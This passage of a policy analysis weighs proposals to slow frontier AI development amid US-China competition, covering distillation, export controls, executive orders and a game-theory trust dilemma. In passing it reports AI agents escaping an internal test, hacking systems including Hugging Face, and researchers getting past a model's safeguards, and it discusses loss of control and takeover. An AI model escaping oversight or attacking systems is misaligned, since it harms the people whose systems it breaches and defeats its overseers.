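The American lead looks much larger when measured by computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the gap in models is small, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese laboratories smuggling chips, renting American ones in foreign data centres and copying American models.

### How much China copies

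The copying is known as distillation. A laboratory sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which avoids much of the cost of producing good training data. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Chinese laboratories are accused of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it with American models.

There is decent evidence that Chinese laboratories distil American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all condemned the practice, and the White House has published a memo on it. Anthropic also cites Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. A former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said the laboratories use it to avoid building their own data pipelines.

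Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. The essay *America First*, published in the weeks after the July letter, admits that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", including one researcher's rough estimate for Kimi K3. It also notes that Chinese teams invented several techniques that American laboratories now use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate because it sells the models that others are accused of copying.

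The share matters a great deal for the arithmetic. Suppose a fraction c of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and this part slows down when the leader does. The rival then draws level after L / ((1 − c)(1 − r)) months, and the delay rises from L to

L / (1 − c) months.

If a leader with a six-month lead slows to half speed, and half of the rival's progress is copied from the leader, the rival slows to three-quarters speed. The rival then needs 24 months to draw level, and the delay is 12 months instead of six. The table applies the same formula to other leads.

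| Lead at the start | Delay with no copying | Delay if half is copied | Delay if three quarters is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (open-weight models, December 2026) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6.5 months (cybersecurity, October 2026) | 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 12 months (low end of Anthropic's goal for 2028) | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

So if the three-month estimate is right, the United States would gain even one year by slowing down alone only if three quarters of China's progress came from copying. The formula also overstates the time gained, because a rival several months behind would still have several months of American work to copy after the leader slowed down, which would delay its own slowdown.

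But copying does not help the leader overall. In the example with a six-month lead, if the United States could block all copying and China did not replace it with its own work, China would slow to half speed. The American industry could then also run at half speed and stay six months ahead indefinitely.

### The argument that the United States can slow down alone

*America First* suggests that if Chinese laboratories copy American ones, slowing the Americans may slow everyone without a treaty. American companies might also keep their lead by slowing their public releases while continuing to improve their internal models. The essay calls this speculation. Slowing only public releases would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

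Another version of the argument relies on the American advantage in chips. Scott Alexander argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which gave it a lead of about one to two years. The safety laws then under discussion would add perhaps 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of demands perhaps another 1%. After both, American companies could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

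Alexander thought decisions about chip exports affected the US lead over China far more than safety testing did. In projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing direct sales of advanced chips could cut that advantage to about two times. A politician who opposes safety testing because of China but supports those sales is giving up much more of the lead than they are protecting.

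This is a strong argument for testing, disclosure and secure data centres, which would cause little delay, but it does not show that the United States could run at half speed and stay ahead. Alexander was discussing modest rules and noted that most people who want a pause want a mutual one. He also inferred a lead of one to two years from compute, whereas the measured gaps between models in 2026 were three to seven months. Either the United States is further ahead in ways that public tests do not capture, or Chinese laboratories have found ways to make up for most of their shortage of chips.

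### Whether an interested company should set the pace

A limit on everyone's speed tends to preserve the current ranking, and Anthropic is at the top. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise its commitments whenever they got in the way. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. David Sacks made a similar charge from the opposite political side. Axios reported in December that he had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules written to suit itself.

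The November essay answers much of Karpf's criticism. Its proposals would give public agencies the power to test models and stop training runs, and would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Karpf had wanted companies to be liable for the harm they cause, and Amodei says that obeying the new rules should not protect them from lawsuits. Sacks's objection is harder to answer, because tougher rules can also favour companies rich enough to comply with them. The best reply is probably to let someone else write the thresholds.

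The companies that oppose slowing down have interests too. Douglas quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who warned in August that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership while foreign models advanced rapidly. The warning has some basis, since one month is a third of a three-month lead, but Meta was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI when he made it.

### What the lead is a lead in

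Amodei's limit can be applied only if someone can say how far ahead the United States is, and Bauschard argues that "lead" is too vague for that. One country could have the best model while the other puts weaker models into more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, engineers and production lines as well as software. In Bauschard's view, a difference matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it break into weapons systems in ways the defender cannot detect or repair.

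Anthropic's May paper gives a partial answer. It separates the intelligence of models from their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and each country's political resilience. The company ranks intelligence first because it expects the abilities of frontier models to affect competition between countries most and to help drive adoption. But it accepts that China could gain the advantage by putting slightly weaker models to use faster. The paper also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. If that is right, a rival that catches up for a few months would not necessarily gain a lasting advantage, and Amodei's limit may be stricter than it needs to be.

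A narrower rule would be easier to apply. Governments could choose the abilities they fear most, such as hacking or weapons design, and measure the gap in each. The cybersecurity estimate allows roughly twice as much delay as the general one, so the choice of ability would matter more than most details of the plan. The industry also has not settled what it would slow. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists possible standards: capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, and the division of resources between deploying current models and developing new ones. In September, Leicht and Singer had seen little response from other companies to Amodei's ideas.

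### Whether China would accept second place

Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but says it must not lead. A freelance policy adviser, writing in The Straits Times in 2026, argues in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called the country "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though the study did not test political leaders.

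Rewording the proposal is easier than changing its terms. A deal that keeps the United States ahead would require China to accept second place in a technology that both sides expect to decide military power. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. On that view, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for could make the period before 2028 more dangerous.

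Anthropic replies that a large lead gives the United States more influence over China's behaviour. It might, but the Chinese officials and advisers who rejected a slowdown in 2026 did so while China was behind. Leicht and Singer think China's refusal probably reflects current relations with Washington and could soften as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Such signs are a more promising reason for China to change its mind than an American lead, and a period of American restraint would give Chinese companies more time to see them.

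Douglas objects that the United States would have to slow down before knowing whether China would follow. That is true, but because it would slow only as far as its lead allows, it would still be ahead if China refused, though by less. It could then return to full speed, having learned something about Beijing's intentions. The best reason to try this early is that a country with no lead would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

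The plan gives less guidance about what to do if the lead runs out before the safety work is finished. Suppose researchers need nine months to make a model safe, but the lead is only six months. A capability threshold would hold the model back for all nine months, while limiting the slowdown to the lead would require the United States to speed up after six. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It is harder to decide what to do if its engineers believe they can build it safely but need three months longer than the lead over China.

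## The view that a country must keep building because its rivals will

Amodei would use the American lead for safety work, but the Trump administration does not want to give up any of it. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on AI. The newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, quotes him as not wanting to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

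The argument for this view has four premises. Bessent has most plainly stated the first, that China will not stop whatever the United States does. Trump has done the same for the second, that whoever leads in AI will gain lasting military and economic power, and Johnson for the third, that the United States therefore hands that power to China if it holds back. Sacks relies on the fourth, that Americans can manage the risks while they keep building, when he leaves safety to the companies. Officials say least about this last premise, but the argument fails without it, because the United States would gain little by staying ahead of China if doing so led to disaster.

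### The evidence for each premise

The best evidence that China would keep building whatever America does comes from chips. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that no change in American policy would persuade China to stop replacing American chipmaking equipment with its own. Allen writes in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on this full time in 2019, when no significant American export controls applied to the company. China also came to dominate solar cells, though Washington had restricted nothing in that industry. Allen thinks that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and go on building its own.

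This is good evidence that China does not want to depend on foreign technology, but weaker evidence that it would refuse a slowdown that also bound the United States. YMTC acted because it feared future controls, and Allen says Chinese leaders saw the American measures against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 as a turning point. American policy affected how hard China tried to become self-sufficient, even if reversing it now would not undo the effect.

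Trump stated the second premise in the foreword to his AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan would enforce export controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Investors expect AI to be valuable. Allen cites forecasts that five American companies would spend more than $450 billion on it in 2026, while the whole Apollo programme cost $326 billion in today's money.

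The strongest evidence that leading in AI brings military power concerns hacking. OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could open new routes to severe harm. A country that has such a model first can repair its own systems and break into other people's. The advantage might not last, because by late-2026 estimates a rival would have something similar within about half a year.

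On the third premise, Chinese companies would probably use any American slowdown to gain ground. The head of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips, not money. Allen thinks that without export controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. This counts heavily against a long pause by the United States alone, but much less against a short or mutual delay.

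Events in 2026 give the fourth premise some support. That summer's hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did little damage, and both companies tightened their safeguards afterwards. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. Fixing faults after they appear also works only while the faults are small enough to recover from.

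### Which American measures can delay a release

The government's delays to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models grew out of fears about hacking. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and officials began work on an executive order. Trump called off that order in May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have let the government examine a model for 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

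Under the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and this part of the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Because the tests concern hacking, a model could be hard to control and still not be covered.

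Ten days later the Commerce Department went further, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos or Fable, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to press reports, another American company had prompted the letter by warning officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities.

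The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department had long held that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over such remote access, which suggests lawmakers did not think it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

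On 26 June the department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. It then lifted the controls altogether, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and to cooperate with the government.

After that, other companies had reason to doubt that government requests were voluntary. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6, and the administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. Officials reportedly finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them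 by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the rules covered. The testers' independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) revealed that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Six companies signed the White House Accord of 29 September, a single page promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It mentions possible future laws or regulations without saying what they would require. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reports that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

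The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. By the end of that month each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by the same date. Some of the controls respond to the summer's break-outs. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should ensure that models do not enter other systems "in unexpected ways". But the pledges are still voluntary, and an auditor might persuade a company to postpone a release but could not order it to. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

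| Measure in 2026 | Can it delay a release? | Can it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Only if the developer takes part, by up to 30 days | No |
| Export controls on Anthropic, 12 June | Yes; Fable was unavailable for 19 days | Possibly, by keeping foreign researchers away from models |
| Request to OpenAI, 26 June | Yes, if the company complies | No |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No | No |
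| Deadlines agreed on 3 December | No | No |

The administration's behaviour is more consistent than it looks, because keeping an existing model away from foreigners does not reduce what the United States can build and may stop a rival from using or copying the model. Such restrictions could still slow development by accident, because American laboratories employ many foreign researchers. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the company's newest models for two weeks.

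### Whether winning would protect the winner

People can accept most of the case for racing and still argue against it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. It argues that, on these assumptions, a race would be too dangerous to be worth winning.

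Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a country a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, since gradual progress would give other countries time to keep up or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a beaten rival could still retaliate. But a system that could overpower the armed forces of a nuclear state could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. Sudden progress would leave them little time to work out how to control it, and methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on a much stronger one. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the sudden gain in power that would make winning so valuable would also make losing control more likely and more harmful.

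They think that even a fully controlled system would threaten the democracy that built it. The few people controlling it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. The secrecy of the current American rules raises a similar but smaller worry. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats.

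Supporters of racing can reply that AI will never be that powerful. Katzke and Futerman accept that most American politicians want a general lead in technology, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. AI might make a country much richer and stronger over decades without being able to defeat an army. But in that case a few months' delay would do little harm, and it is hard to see why "whoever wins AI, wins". The argument for refusing any delay holds only if AI is powerful enough to settle the contest between countries without seriously endangering its owner.

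A better reply accepts the danger but says that holding back would not remove it. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports their opponents. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if the United States builds one. If it does not, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider as disastrous as losing control. Building is then safer for the United States. But anything that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would make holding back safer, so this reply depends on the first premise.

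### Whether a dash for dominance invites attack

A government that expects its rival to become unbeatable has a reason to act first. It could hack or bomb data centres and chip factories while it still has the means, and hope that the fighting stays limited. *The Manhattan Trap* describes three ways a country might race without running this risk:

- Its rivals do not understand what is at stake. But then they are not racing, and there is no need to race them.
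- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, given the size of the data centres and the fact that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- Its rivals think they can still win. But then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

The United States gains little by racing if China can steal the weights of American models, but preventing that theft would give China more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

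Supporters of racing can reply that China would risk nuclear retaliation if it attacked American data centres, and that American companies have led for years without provoking a war. There is little direct evidence that a country that was behind would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which such countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players in a game don't risk real destruction. Still, deterrence is a strange argument for racing, because it protects American data centres only while each side can destroy the other, and a decisive advantage would end this mutual threat. The danger would therefore be greatest just before the United States gained that advantage.

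### How sure a government needs to be

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Each country would hold back if it expected the other to, and would race if it expected the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever it expected the other to do. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none.

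These scores show how much trust is needed. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if

10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9.

To hold back, a government would need to be only about 11% sure that its rival would do the same, so Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

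But the result depends heavily on scoring the country left behind at zero. If that country might lose its independence, −50 could be more realistic. Holding back is then worth 60p − 50, and a government would need to be more than 86% sure that its rival would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, which is a good reason to choose the lower score. Much of the disagreement about racing is over how bad it would be for a country to stop alone.

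On either set of scores, the choice depends on what the rival would do, and neither government has seriously tried to find out. Bessent speaks as if there were no chance of Chinese restraint, and Chinese commentators are just as sure about American motives. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Fudan University scholar who thinks American AI policy is increasingly focused on containing China and risks pushing safety aside.

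In a trust dilemma, a country that would gladly stop building if its rival did will keep building for as long as the rival does, and so will a country that would never stop. Watching a country build therefore does not show which kind it is. To find out, someone has to offer mutual restraint. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing might be interested, because an out-of-control AI system could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

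Supporters of racing can object that China might accept an offer of mutual restraint and then cheat. That is a good reason not to rely on a promise nobody can check, but the United States could still make the offer without losing any of its lead, because it could keep building while it waited for a reply.

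## The view from Beijing: development first, and rules that do not favour the leader

Whether China would accept mutual restraint depends partly on why it rejected the American appeals of 2026. Chinese officials and commentators gave four main reasons. They said that a slowdown proposed by the leading country would preserve that country's lead, and that it was unfair for the United States to ask for a slowdown while restricting China's supply of chips. They treated development as a national goal and a right of poorer countries. They also wanted Washington to bind its own companies before asking anything of Chinese ones. A government could hold all four views and still think advanced AI is very dangerous, which seems to be roughly Beijing's position.

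### Who is speaking

The foreign ministry speaks for the government, but its spokespeople say little. CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026) reports the ministry's position just after the September summit, and the headline covers most of that position.

The complaint about a frozen advantage comes from state and party media and from scholars, not from the foreign ministry's reply to Amodei. The conditions for talks came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The *Global Times*, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviews experts who mostly agree with one another. Gao Wen, who spoke in Hong Kong, advises the state. University scholars have looser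 ties to the state, although they rarely contradict the leadership in public on such a sensitive matter.

### A freeze proposed by the leader

Amodei gave his Chinese critics their best evidence when he wrote that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allows. Qi (2026) interviewed three analysts for the *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, and they saw the American debate as a contest over how to hold China back. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Xin Qiang of Fudan University was more careful, telling Chen that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages.

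Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed. The terms look equal, but China would now need 12 months to reach the level the United States has today, so the lead has doubled. In general, if both slow to a fraction r of full speed, a lead of L months becomes

L / r months.

The gap in capability stays the same size. Whether that gap or the time lag matters more depends on what a country can do with the better model in the meantime. A military planner in Beijing would probably worry about the extra six months.

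Other parts of the *Global Times* argument are weaker. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down", but about ten weeks later Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, though the six-week delay did not put its position at much risk. Qi's experts also say that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both aim to contain China. If both positions count as containment, it is hard to see what American policy could count against the theory. A Fudan University analysis gives more attention to commercial motives, and notes the short time between Anthropic's call for a pause and its plans for a stock market listing. Karpf made a similar complaint in the United States.

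The chip restrictions make the appeal look worse from Beijing. Amodei called for a slowdown and tighter export controls in the same essay. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that some analysts already consider the controls a form of pacing that Washington imposes on China alone. In Trump's first term, according to Fudan University, American restrictions applied to specific firms, such as Huawei, and specific transactions. Since 2022 they have covered whole classes of chips. A Chinese official who agreed to slow down would be adding a voluntary limit to these controls, with no promise that the controls would end.

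China's lack of access to the strongest models is a related grievance. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected users that, according to an essay in China-US Focus, included the American and British governments. Bloomberg's sources say Chinese officials fear someone could use the model against China and question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. A pause at that point would have left other governments with a hacking tool that China was still months from matching.

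This is the strongest of the four reasons, but lifting the controls might not change China's answer. They did not come up at the May summit, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing being less eager for relief while it builds its own chip industry. The research firm Trivium China describes a hard line in Beijing against importing Nvidia's chips.

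### Development, and American companies first

The idea behind Gao's remark, that development is paramount, has a long history in Chinese diplomacy. In November 2025 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, named four "red lines" that the United States should not cross. McCarthy's *China warns Taiwan and human rights remain among its ‘red lines’* lists them as Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. By including development, Xie treated limits on it as an attack on sovereignty. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia similarly called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not jeopardise after years of narrowing the gap.

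Chinese diplomats make the same claim for other countries. At the UN's dialogue on AI in Geneva in July, China's representative, Jia Guide, said his country was helping others share the benefits of AI and wanted to bridge the divide between countries that have it and those that lack it. A freeze would suit the countries that already have the technology, which is a serious objection to withholding chips or models from poorer countries. It is a weaker objection to a pause on frontier training, because clinics and schools in poor countries could keep using every existing model, and those models would keep getting cheaper to run.

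Faisal reports that in Hong Kong, Gong Ke suggested treating AI like civil aviation, where companies must meet strict safety requirements while engineers keep innovating. The comparison allows for more restraint than Gong seemed to want, because aviation regulators certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers and have grounded whole fleets after crashes they could not explain.

The fourth reason is Yuyuan Tantian's second condition, that Washington must investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before it asks China to restrict releases or disclose risks. The post, "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease" (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), also repeats a charge from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting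 U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese experts made a milder version of the argument in May. They said that China already regulates its companies and the United States should start by governing its own.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. "Most" seems generous, because the audits are more than a year away, only one state requires them, and the companies' December promise to hire auditors is voluntary. But Washington could meet the rest without slowing anyone down, by publishing its testing rules and making audits compulsory. If Beijing still refused to discuss limits after that, the condition would look like an excuse.

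The other condition, separating genuine security threats from technological competition, would be harder to meet. Yuyuan Tantian wants all the parties to decide jointly which is which, and that would give each of them a veto. China could refuse to call any Chinese model a genuine threat, and the United States could refuse to call Mythos one when China complained about it.

### Warnings from the same government

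On 14 September, the day the foreign ministry criticised fear-mongering, a Chinese standards committee published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the committee, which worked with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework sorts risks into types and sets out technical and administrative responses. The new edition covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, all of which also appear in Amodei's essay. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety in China, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

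The state security minister's essay on six risks appeared that same weekend, and Rao describes its warnings about economic and social stability as well as the political regime. In July, Xi had already called for measures "to forestall loss of control". That quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which collected Chinese statements that suggest a wish to cooperate and so leaves out less promising ones. A column in Jewish World Review reports one of those. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others, implicitly complaining about American export controls.

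Chinese concern about losing control of AI seems to have grown during 2026, though from a low level. Before the summer's break-outs, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, might escape control. It ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought a loss of control unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By September the regulator itself was warning about loss of control, *AI Safety in China* reported.

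The two countries may not mean the same thing by the phrase. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found that it has many definitions in China. A security official in Beijing may be thinking of a chatbot that spreads forbidden political ideas, while Amodei means a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. An agreed list of incidents to report through the new channel might settle the meaning in a way that the framework's chapter headings cannot.

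### What China's rules cover and what they leave alone

China has regulated AI services for longer than the United States and in more detail. Since 2022, companies have had to register certain recommendation algorithms with the government. Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file details with the regulator. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values" and not encourage people to overthrow the state.

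A technical standard from 2024 turns these duties into tests. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. To stop developers from passing with a model that refuses everything, the standard also requires at least 500 questions that the model should answer, of which the model may refuse no more than 5%. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video have had to carry labels, some visible to users and others stored in the file's metadata.

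Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that in 2026 Beijing shifted its focus from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. A new policy on AI agents calls for stricter filing, testing and certification in fields such as finance, health care and the courts.

None of these measures limits how capable a model may become. The 2023 rules set no limit on compute and no capability threshold at which training must stop. They also exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory could train agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and use them internally, without filing anything under those rules.

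The safety framework discusses more extreme dangers, but it is guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the regulator keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework instead of new binding laws. Some of the framework's remedies are weak. The 2025 edition warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and proposed strengthening assessments of how security flaws spread from one model to another. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this remedy unsatisfying but thought it significant that the committee had admitted the risk.

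Chinese practice resembles American practice more than either government admits, because officials in both countries can delay the deployment of models while training continues. Trivium China reports that Beijing is willing to slow model releases, and the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Su thinks China's central control over infrastructure and business might help it respond to an AI disaster, but Wang doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control over AI.

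### The organisation China offers instead

Beijing's main alternative to pacing is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Xi repeated the proposal that autumn at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that its timeline, leadership and structure were still unclear. Xi opened the organisation in July 2026. The Center for American Progress calls it Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's supply-chain initiative, although the Chinese proposal predates Pax Silica by about five months.

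In October Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang invited foreign business leaders to support the organisation and take part in its development. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) gives the organisation's purposes as shared prosperity and common security, but mentions no member states, inspections or limits.

An organisation that could restrict development would have to know where the advanced chips are and be able to go into data centres to check what is running there. Its members would also have to agree on what happens to a country that breaks the limits. A cooperation body can share models, train engineers and write standards without any of this, and governments can join without changing their own plans much. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that China's regulator would keep to its own system at home while the new organisation represented China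 and its allies abroad. If so, the organisation would have little influence over Chinese laboratories.

China's emphasis on openness could make later limits harder to enforce. Many observers took Xi's opening speech as support for open-weight models. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) describes an interview in which Xie defended them. He pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to stop the attack by OpenAI's agents, and concluded that openness does not create insecurity. The case shows that defenders can benefit from capable models that are free to download, but attackers can download them too, as China's own framework warned.

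China's commitment to open models may not be permanent. Some experts took the passage on risk in Xi's speech to mean that China might restrict open models if they caused security problems. In October China introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open release.

### Whether China is racing towards the same goal

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks the race will take a decade. In her view, the countries are competing over whose technology the developing world runs on, who writes the rules and whose industries get the most value from AI. Chinese domestic policy fits this description fairly well. The latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of its main strategies, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. *China's AI strategy hailed* (Yang, 2026) quotes a speaker at a Hong Kong forum in March who noted how strongly the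 government promotes AI use by companies and public bodies. A country with these aims would keep building at about the same speed even if the United States stopped.

However, Chinese companies are also trying to build frontier models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies, note that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai now discuss AGI publicly. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on behalf of Anthropic that Beijing was "mobilizing vast national resources" to catch up with the United States and surpass it. Anthropic benefits if people believe this, but the Chinese models are good evidence of ambition. Perhaps the state mainly pays for the use of AI, while laboratories pursue AGI for their own reasons and officials see no need to stop them.

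The difference would matter in a negotiation. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories would give up little by accepting a ceiling on the most capable models, as long as models below the ceiling were good enough for the work. The same ceiling would be a much larger concession for a government that expected AI to decide military power. Negotiators might start with Gao's exception for systems that could rewrite their own goals, which overlap with the self-improving systems that Amodei most wants to slow down.

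### Whether China would accept an equal ceiling

American proposals have so far been unequal. Amodei's would keep the United States ahead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that would put "some constraints" on China's AI development and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities, as quoted by Brookings. Bessent said that the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead", according to ORF Middle East. China's refusal of such terms is weak evidence of how it would respond to equal ones.

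But a limit can be equal in several ways, and each would change the American lead differently. The table assumes that the lead is six months and that both sides keep their promises.

| The same rule for both countries | What happens to the American lead | Who is likelier to object |
|---|---|---|
| Work at half speed | It grows to 12 months | China |
| Stop at a fixed level of capability | It disappears about six months after the United States reaches that level | The United States |
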